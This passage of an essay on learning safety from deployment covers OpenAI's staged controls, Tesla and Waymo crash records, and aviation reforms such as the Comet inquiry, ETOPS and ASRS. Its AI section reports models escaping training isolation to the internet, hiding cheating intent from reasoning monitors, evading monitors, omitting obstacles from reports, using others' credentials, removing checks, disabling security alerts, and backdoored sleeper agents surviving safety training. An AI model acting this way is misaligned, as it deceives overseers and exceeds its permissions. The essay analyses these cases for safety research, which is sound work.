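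The assumption also concerns general ability, but safety depends on what models do with that ability. In the table above, one quantity changes smoothly while another changes dangerously. Robert Trager's condition that the steps between models must be small enough for lessons to transfer is harder to meet than it sounds, because a step that is small on a benchmark may have large consequences.

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, made a different argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argued that people will probably solve a problem if they can see it, try a fix and check the result. If AI causes a catastrophe, it will therefore probably be through a problem that this process didn't solve, perhaps because the system improved too quickly or because it looked safe when it was not. He concluded that safety research should concentrate on those cases. On this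 view, OpenAI's success in reducing flattery is nearly irrelevant to the largest risks, because flattery is a fault people can see and fix.

Wentworth is right that successful repairs are a biased sample, since nobody can repair a fault they haven't noticed. But he is too confident about visible problems. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' messages in late May, when there was still time to act, but the company let the tests continue. People can fail to use a process that would have worked, so better reporting and more willingness to stop may prevent some catastrophes without any advance in theory.

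Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of advanced AI, doubts that practice on weaker systems can be enough. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it has the wrong goals. They can learn from earlier failures, but a failure from that point on would kill them. He also expected many of the problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous.

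OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", which fits the hope that serious but survivable failures will come before any fatal one. Yudkowsky's argument also allows for such warnings. He argues that they cannot prove the next system is safe, because that system will have an opportunity that no earlier one had. For example, the behavior of a model that could not take over its developer's computers does not show what a later model will do when it can.

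Supporters of gradual exposure can reply that developers choose how large the critical step is. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, and monitors and isolation can contain a system with bad intentions, a failure on the first critical try need not be fatal. This is the best answer available, but OpenAI had neither condition securely in place in July. It is also weaker against a model that behaves well only until it has a real chance of success, because small steps would then make the earlier record of good behavior longer and more reassuring.

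OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, but it has become more doubtful that safety evidence from one generation of models carries over to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues. It concedes that this evidence will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* added that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

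OpenAI has also proposed controlling the size of the steps through a series of agreed capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would probably also miss a change in persistence like the one OpenAI saw in 2026. OpenAI therefore accepts Trager's condition in principle, but nobody yet has a good way to measure whether a step is small.

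### Faults that training may hide

OpenAI repaired its long-running model by turning observed failures into tests and training against some of their causes. The company found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But training can only remove faults that someone sees. Suppose a model has 100 ways of misbehaving and monitors can detect 90 of them. If training removes all 90, reported failures fall to zero and the developer no longer has any sign of the ten that remain.

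Training can also teach a model to conceal a fault. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. This is a serious problem for methods that rely on reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's long-running model had announced that it was getting round a control, and a later model might do so without saying so.

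Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether safety training would remove a fault that researchers had planted. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived the usual safety training. Training the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer but weren't. The experiment shows that a hidden fault can survive safety training, but not how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers planted the fault themselves.

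The newest models give some reason for concern. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on the two models it released in November 2026. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score means OpenAI is losing ground. That suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is also consistent with no change in how the models behave outside tests.

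*How we measure alignment* reports some contrary evidence from OpenAI's study of models that often reason about how they will be judged in tests or training. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when tested. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, at least on whether they obey warnings. The finding can't rule out faults that neither the tests nor the monitors detect.

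OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents change the task, watch the response and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. This search can find rare failures before they harm anyone, but it can miss failures in situations the agents don't try. A model that recognises artificial situations could also mislead the agents.

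### Limited use before wide release

OpenAI had long recognised in its rules that a model could be dangerous before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have sufficient safeguards during the development of any model that reaches "Critical" capability, the level above "High", whether or not it plans to release the model.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organisations, with plans to include paying ChatGPT users within days. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A limited release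 that lasts a few days can reveal an obvious fault, like the flattery in GPT-4o's update, but not emotional dependence or any other harm that takes weeks to develop.

OpenAI also slowed development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company had also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. In late September it held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI found this fault and acted on it before exposing the public, whereas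 it had released the GPT-4o update even though its own testers disliked it.

OpenAI paused training again after another escape. On 20 September an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the task after two and a half hours. The pause that followed covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until 1 October. These details come from a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The escape showed that the summer's repairs had been incomplete, but OpenAI responded within hours, whereas it had let similar behaviour continue for weeks in May and June.

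Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that by late October OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without any internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's whole procedure as three stages, with a safety review that a model must pass before moving from one to the next.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
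|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' real work, outside those environments | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by many people and organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation after the event |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment enough to rely on it. It also runs experiments at this stage that are much larger than ordinary use. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI once combined 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. Experience with ChatGPT is a poor guide to what such a group might do. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system now stops the task automatically. Staff can also order a research task to stop, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds.

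Internal deployment carries different risks because the model can now reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. It is also where the company expects to learn how the model behaves in real work, after staff have tested it on replayed coding sessions and in other ways. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, an employee asked an agent not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat service, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. Testers would probably not have thought of that misunderstanding, but it took only a few employees to find it.

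Evidence now comes before wider access, which is close to the order Shevlane and colleagues recommended in 2023. Wide release remains the last stage and can still add to that evidence. OpenAI points out that internal use reflects its own researchers' habits, so the findings may not apply to other people's work. Its automatic safeguards also block some actions before anyone can see what the model would have done next.

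These precautions slow the company down, which could let rivals get ahead. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that it had paused training despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, though it said that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Some companies are therefore willing to slow down for a few weeks, but it is less certain that they would do so for much longer while a competitor continued. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after it had held back GPT-6.1, and the report that thezvi quotes describes Astra as the company's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement.

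Until recently, OpenAI was almost the only judge of whether a model was ready for the next stage. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that claim. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR will be able to look for faults during training, which it could not do when the agents began leaving each other messages in May.

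## Driver assistance and driverless cars on public roads

Tesla and Waymo have spent more than ten years teaching computers to drive on American roads. Tesla's method is close to early wide release. It sold driver assistance to anyone who bought its cars, told the owners to keep watching the road, and improved the software with data from their cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, uses a limited release that grows in steps. It first ran a few cars with trained staff at the wheel, removed the staff once it judged the system ready, and then expanded city by city.

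Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Level 2 systems. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible for what it does. Waymo's cars are Level 4. They drive themselves within a limited area, and no one on board has to be ready to take over.

### The same crash, seven years apart

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), thought the driver had probably been distracted for at least seven seconds, Automotive Fleet reported. Tesla then changed Autopilot so that drivers who ignored its warnings could lose the use of it for the rest of the trip. In July 2023 another Tesla hit the side of a truck turning across its path on a Virginia highway, and someone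 died. NHTSA again concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

Early use of Autopilot revealed its main weakness, which was that drivers stopped watching the road. NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 August 2021 after crashes into emergency vehicles, according to its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of these for reasons such as too little data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 145 involved cars leaving slippery roads, and 111 happened after drivers accidentally switched off the automatic steering. The other 211, in which the Tesla drove into something in front of it, killed 14 people.

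For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so most of these drivers had plenty of room to react. In 82% of the 135 cases where NHTSA could tell, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's own checks on whether they were paying attention, so those checks failed. NHTSA's findings don't show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because the agency looked only at crashes and not at the far more numerous uneventful trips.

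Tesla probably didn't need a large fleet to learn this. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on the system's use. When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. Other companies also generally chose modest names with words like "assist", whereas "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control.

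The data was also limited, because Tesla mostly received it for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only if the car still had a working antenna and a mobile signal. Airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no data from the car. The share of failures that the developer learned about, *r* in the earlier calculation, was therefore low for all but the worst crashes.

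### A recall that was easy to deliver and hard to judge

Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its American cars with Autopilot in December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began. The recall was a software update, so owners didn't have to take their cars anywhere. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as updated, almost 99%. Few industries can repair two million products so easily, but deciding that the repair was necessary took a long time.

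The update made the warnings larger and checked drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and when they were near traffic lights off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting that made it harder to accidentally switch off only half the system, but owners of existing cars had to turn it on in a menu.

NHTSA soon opened a second investigation, into whether the repair worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, including examples of all three earlier types. When the agency's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of one of the new checks since the recall. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University,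 told Transport Topics that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". The 20 crashes can't show whether he was right, because a partly successful repair would also leave some crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles cars had driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which it would need to know to compare crash rates.

### Full Self-Driving in glare and at red lights

FSD can drive in city traffic, so it has to handle many more situations than Autopilot was designed for. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. This made the fleet's earlier record weaker evidence of safety, since those miles had been driven with different sensors.

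In November 2023 a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian in Arizona. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers this crash and eight others in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect that its cameras had very poor visibility or warned the driver only just before the impact. Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on a fix the next day, seven months after the death. Tesla concluded that the fix might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company admitted that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that some crashes may be missing from the count.

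NHTSA moved this investigation to a more serious stage in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million cars. In July the agency demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The title is suggestive, but it doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers knew when the company removed the radar.

NHTSA (2025) opened another investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, into cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. It began with 58 incidents, which included 14 crashes and injured 23 people. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that complaints had risen to 62 by December 2025. Several cars had run the light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla acted to address the problem there, but that doesn't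 tell us whether the software has become better at red lights elsewhere. Some cars also changed lanes into oncoming traffic with little warning, and a supervising driver is a poor safeguard when there is no time to react.

Tesla's approach worked much better for a parking feature. "Actually smart summon" lets owners move a car a short distance by phone, and the cars sometimes hit gates, garage doors and parked vehicles. About 2.59 million cars had the feature. Tesla sent out a series of updates, and NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026 without finding any injuries, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The argument for early wide release is strongest in cases like this, where faults are easy to see and the damage is minor. Tesla could also update its cars' software for highway driving, but faults there were harder to see and did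 more damage.

### Waymo's small fleet

When Waymo (2023) first described its cars' record, they had driven about a million miles without anyone at the wheel. By June 2024 they had driven 22 million, with about 300 cars in each of Waymo's two main markets, San Francisco and Phoenix (The Verge Today, 2024). The total passed 220 million in March 2026.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, published the main peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers the first 56.7 million of these miles and compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road, whoever was at fault. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo also reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

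Waymo's latest figures are not peer-reviewed, but they cover almost four times the distance. *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (CleanTechnica, 2026) gives the percentage reductions in crashes, and *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the number of crashes avoided. Dividing the number avoided by the percentage reduction gives roughly how many crashes Waymo expected from human drivers, and subtracting the number avoided from that gives roughly how many Waymo had. The last column shows how much the result could vary by chance alone. It treats the human rate as exactly known, so the true ranges are somewhat wider.

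| Crashes in 220 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag inflated | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

That is about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.9. According to Waymo, the reduction in serious crashes was 92% at the end of 2025, but there have been so few of these crashes that the small improvement since then is not evidence of a real change.

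Waymo's employees chose the human benchmark, which is a reason for caution. The benchmark is hard to set partly because people don't report all their minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on that estimate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for people driving new cars with modern safety features. Waymo took part in that study too, but it would have to be wrong about both crash records and insurance claims, which are quite different, for there to be no large reduction.

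*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate on American roads in 2022 at about 1.34 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 224 million miles without a death to show that its cars did better than that. For injury crashes, at 3.9 per million miles, it would need less than 800,000 miles without one. A company with a small fleet can find out quite soon whether its cars injure people less often than human drivers do, but a large fleet makes it possible to find out about deaths much sooner. Two million cars that each drove 20 miles a day on Autopilot would cover 224 million miles in less than a week.

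Waymo did not catch every problem as it steadily expanded. In Austin, Texas, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The city's school district counted at least 19 cases in the autumn of 2025, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 cars that December, but its cars passed stopped buses again in January. No child was hurt in these cases, so none appear in the crash statistics above. Dangerous behaviour can therefore persist for months while the injury figures look excellent. Waymo's first fix failed, as Tesla's may have, but Waymo's failure was easier to detect because the buses had cameras and the school district was counting the cases.

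### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, also ran a small driverless fleet. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, and testers might easily have missed the possibility that a person was trapped underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to correct the software. But in its first accounts to the authorities, it had not told them that the car had dragged the person. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors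 stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise had a serious failure and was not honest about it, even though its release was limited. The limited release meant that few cars were on the road and that the state could remove them at once. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying members of the public. Tesla needed none of these permits for FSD because a human driver remained responsible.

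Tesla has reported some crashes late, and it has much of the detail removed from the public version of its reports. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes within days, and in August 2025 it began auditing Tesla reports that had arrived "several months or more" late, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). In two fatal crashes, Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and the company redacted the reasons, according to Popa's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same difficulty in November. Asking a regulator to keep details confidential is far less serious than misleading the authorities, as Cruise did, but other developers and the public still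 can't learn from a crash when they don't know what the car did.

### Why nobody can compare the two crash rates

Tesla's and Waymo's crashes per mile are not directly comparable, partly because they come from different kinds of road. Drivers use Autopilot largely on highways, where there are few pedestrians or junctions and crashes are rarer per mile. The human benchmarks on Waymo's data page are for ordinary streets. A fair comparison would also have to allow for weather, traffic and time of day.

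The second obstacle is that drivers correct some of the system's mistakes before they cause a crash. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its drivers correct 99% of them. It will crash once every million miles. A system that makes a dangerous mistake only every 100,000 miles, but whose drivers correct 90% of them, will crash just as often, even though it is ten times better. Tesla's figures describe the car and driver together, so even a very good figure wouldn't show how safe the car would be without a driver.

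Reporting rules also make it harder to compare driverless cars with Level 2 systems. Driverless operators must report far more minor crashes to NHTSA than makers of Level 2 systems, so a scrape that would appear in Waymo's record may not appear in Tesla's. Tesla's published crash rates count only crashes that deploy airbags or similar devices, which excludes most crashes. Tesla still accounts for most of the Level 2 crashes in NHTSA's records, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this mainly to the size of its fleet. Crash counts can't show how safe Tesla's system is without the number of miles driven.

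### The people who never agreed to take part

Tesla's owners chose to buy the system, and the company says it has repeatedly told them to be ready to take over, though the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" may have undermined that warning. Other road users received no warning and had no choice, but some of them have been hurt or killed. In March 2023 a Tesla hit a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina. In 2026 a Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*), and another crossed a central reservation and killed a member of a school board (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Driver assistance was on in both of the 2026 crashes, although that alone doesn't prove it caused them.

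Pedestrians in San Francisco and Phoenix didn't agree to share the road with Waymo either. The difference is that, on the available evidence, Waymo's cars injure them much less often than human drivers would have, and the state could at least refuse permission on their behalf. Waymo also had paid staff at the wheel when its system was weakest. But if its cars are as safe as they appear, Waymo's slowness also does harm, because people are being injured in cities it hasn't reached. The research organisation RAND used this reasoning when it estimated that releasing driverless cars early would save lives.

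None of this shows that the larger fleet produced the safer system. Tesla had millions of cars on the road while Waymo had hundreds, yet Waymo was years ahead in carrying the public without a driver, and of the two, only Waymo has good evidence of fewer injuries. Tesla's data may still be useful, since Waymo's lead may owe more to its radar, laser sensors and detailed maps than to how it released its cars. A company with Waymo's equipment and Tesla's fleet might have learned faster than either, but no one has tried it.

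Tesla has now started to remove the driver too. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began with a small number of cars and plans to add vehicles and places gradually. Within weeks, someone petitioned the agency to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in school zones, and included three links to video footage (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). NHTSA hasn't yet decided whether the complaint is justified. Although Tesla had more than a decade of data from its customers' cars, it chose to begin its driverless service in one city, much as Waymo had.

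## Aviation: learning from service

In 1929 commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown. The same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year, according to John Downer's *Book Review* of a study of airline safety. Airliners became much safer partly because engineers found out why they failed and changed them. Aviation is therefore an obvious precedent for learning from use, but some of the lessons came from accidents that killed passengers, and engineers learned far more from some kinds of failure than from others.

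### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in May 1952. A year later one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and an inquiry blamed the storm. On 10 January 1954 another broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The Comets stopped flying while de Havilland modified them "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, these included metal fatigue (cracks that grow under repeated loads) in the wings but not in the fuselage. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March, and 16 days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The authorities then withdrew permission for the type to fly.

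Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* described how investigators at Farnborough built a steel tank around the fuselage of another Comet, with the wings sticking out through rubber seals. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then repeatedly pumped more into the cabin to imitate the pressure of each flight. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would crack the fuselage without blowing it apart. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its fuselage split at the corner of a squarish window after the equivalent of 1,830 more. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples one 900, and wreckage from Elba had fatigue cracks at a similar corner.

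De Havilland had done its own fatigue testing, but only after Comets had been carrying passengers for a year. Its test fuselage lasted 16,000 cycles, compared with a planned life of 10,000. But the company had earlier pumped the same fuselage up to twice the normal pressure to prove its strength. The overload made the metal around the windows more resistant to fatigue than it was in the aircraft that airlines were flying.

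The early flights were misleading too. The rule of three assumes that every use has the same chance of failure, but failure from fatigue becomes more likely with each flight an aircraft makes. If ten aircraft each make 500 flights without trouble, those 5,000 flights are almost no evidence about whether any of them will fail on its thousandth flight.

A water-tank test on a fresh fuselage would probably have revealed the Comet's weakness before it carried paying passengers, but engineers in 1952 knew too little about fatigue to see that their own test was unrealistic. British rules of 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests. Later Comets had oval windows. Modern airliners must also be able to fly safely with some damage between inspections, a standard that grew out of both the Comet's design philosophy and the more cautious one Boeing used for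 its 707.

These lessons applied well to other manufacturers' aircraft because their pressurised metal cabins were subject to the same physics. De Havilland gained little from the lessons, although it had suffered the losses behind them. By the time the improved Comet 4 appeared, the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 dominated the market, according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*.

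### Twin engines over the ocean

A twin-engine aeroplane can fly on one engine, but over an ocean it may have to do so for hours. The FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008) applies special rules, called ETOPS (extended operations), to twin-engine flights whose routes go more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport at single-engine speed. Permission to fly farther depends on how often engines shut down in flight.

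Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, a manufacturer can qualify through service experience. The world fleet of its aeroplane-engine combination must normally have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours, and the fleet's average shutdown rate over 12 months must be low enough.

Take the limit for diversions of up to 180 minutes, which is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. An eight-hour flight uses 16 engine-hours, so the chance of a shutdown is 16 × 0.00002, or 3.2 in 10,000. The chance that the other engine then fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, we can multiply the two, which gives about 2 flights in 100 million. In general, for a shutdown rate *λ* per engine-hour, a flight of *T* hours and a diversion of *D* hours, the chance of losing both engines is about

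$$2T\lambda \times D\lambda = 2TD\lambda^2$$

The table applies this to the regulation's limits. Its last row uses a four-hour diversion as an example of the category beyond 180 minutes.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of one shutdown in an eight-hour flight | Flights in 100 million that lose both engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 8 in 10,000 | 8 |
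| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 3.2 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 0.6 |

The calculated danger falls even though the diversions get longer, because the rate is squared. A manufacturer whose fleet meets only the 0.05 limit must also list repairs that would bring the rate down to 0.02. According to training material from ARSA (2024), an association of aircraft repair companies, the fleet must also stay within a limit after approval.

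ETOPS works largely because single shutdowns are fairly common and usually harmless. Airlines would need more than 150 million flights without a double failure to confirm the figure of 2 in 100 million directly. The required 250,000 engine-hours amount to only about 15,600 eight-hour flights, but at the 0.02 limit those flights should produce about five single shutdowns. An engine with twice that shutdown rate would still have about a 7% chance of producing five or fewer, which is one reason to keep counting shutdowns after approval.

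The manufacturer must also find the cause of each shutdown and show that its repair works. The regulation makes exceptions, such as when nobody can determine the cause or when the fleet already meets the stricter limits.

This calculation can be badly wrong if a single cause can stop both engines. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has such a cause, for example contaminated fuel. That adds 32 double failures per 100 million flights to the original 2. Making engines more reliable does less to prevent these added failures, because halving the shutdown rate cuts independent double failures by three quarters but those with a common cause only by half.

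One failure can also cause another. In 1992 an engine broke off an El Al Boeing 747 and knocked off the engine beside it, and the aircraft crashed. Nobody can calculate the probability of an unforeseen shared cause, so the FAA also requires designs that keep systems separate. An ETOPS aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electrical power, and a twin-engine aircraft that flies more than 180 minutes from a suitable airport may need another power source for some of its fuel pumps.

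AI developers face the same problem when they rely on several safeguards. If a model does something dangerous in one task in 10,000 and its monitor misses one dangerous act in 100, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one undetected act per million tasks. But if the monitor is a similar model that misjudges the same situations, it might miss most of the dangerous acts, and the true rate would be close to one in 10,000.

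The FAA doesn't always require a long service record. According to its *Airworthiness standards*, 180-minute ETOPS approval once normally required a year of reliable flying with 120-minute approval. The current regulation also allows Early ETOPS, which relies on extensive tests, and a route that combines tests with service and requires only 15,000 engine-hours. A manufacturer that uses either must identify relevant problems on its earlier aircraft and explain what it has done to prevent each of them on the new one.

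### Protecting people who report mistakes

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. That crew told their company, which told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

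The FAA responded by paying NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. Pilots had less reason to fear reporting to NASA because, unlike the FAA, it doesn't punish pilots who break FAA rules. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 safety alerts since the system opened. The reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from unnecessary activity during critical parts of a flight.

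A pilot who reports a mistake may be admitting to a violation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation they report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, violations that reveal a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA's analysts remove names from each report, return the identifying part to its author and destroy the original. The FAA may not ask who wrote a report, and NASA says it has never revealed an author's identity. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, says that James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, fought to make the immunity strong enough that people would report their mistakes.

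Immunity raises the share of failures that people report (*r* in the earlier calculation), which reduces the harm done before the first warning without adding any flights. But voluntary reports can't measure how often things go wrong. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when far fewer people flew, and a rise in another year might only mean that pilots had become more willing to report.

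NASA can't order anyone to fix anything either. After one report about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X. Other warnings have had less effect. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators soon found that there had been many close calls in the area (Boeing Center for Aviation and Aerospace Safety, 2025).

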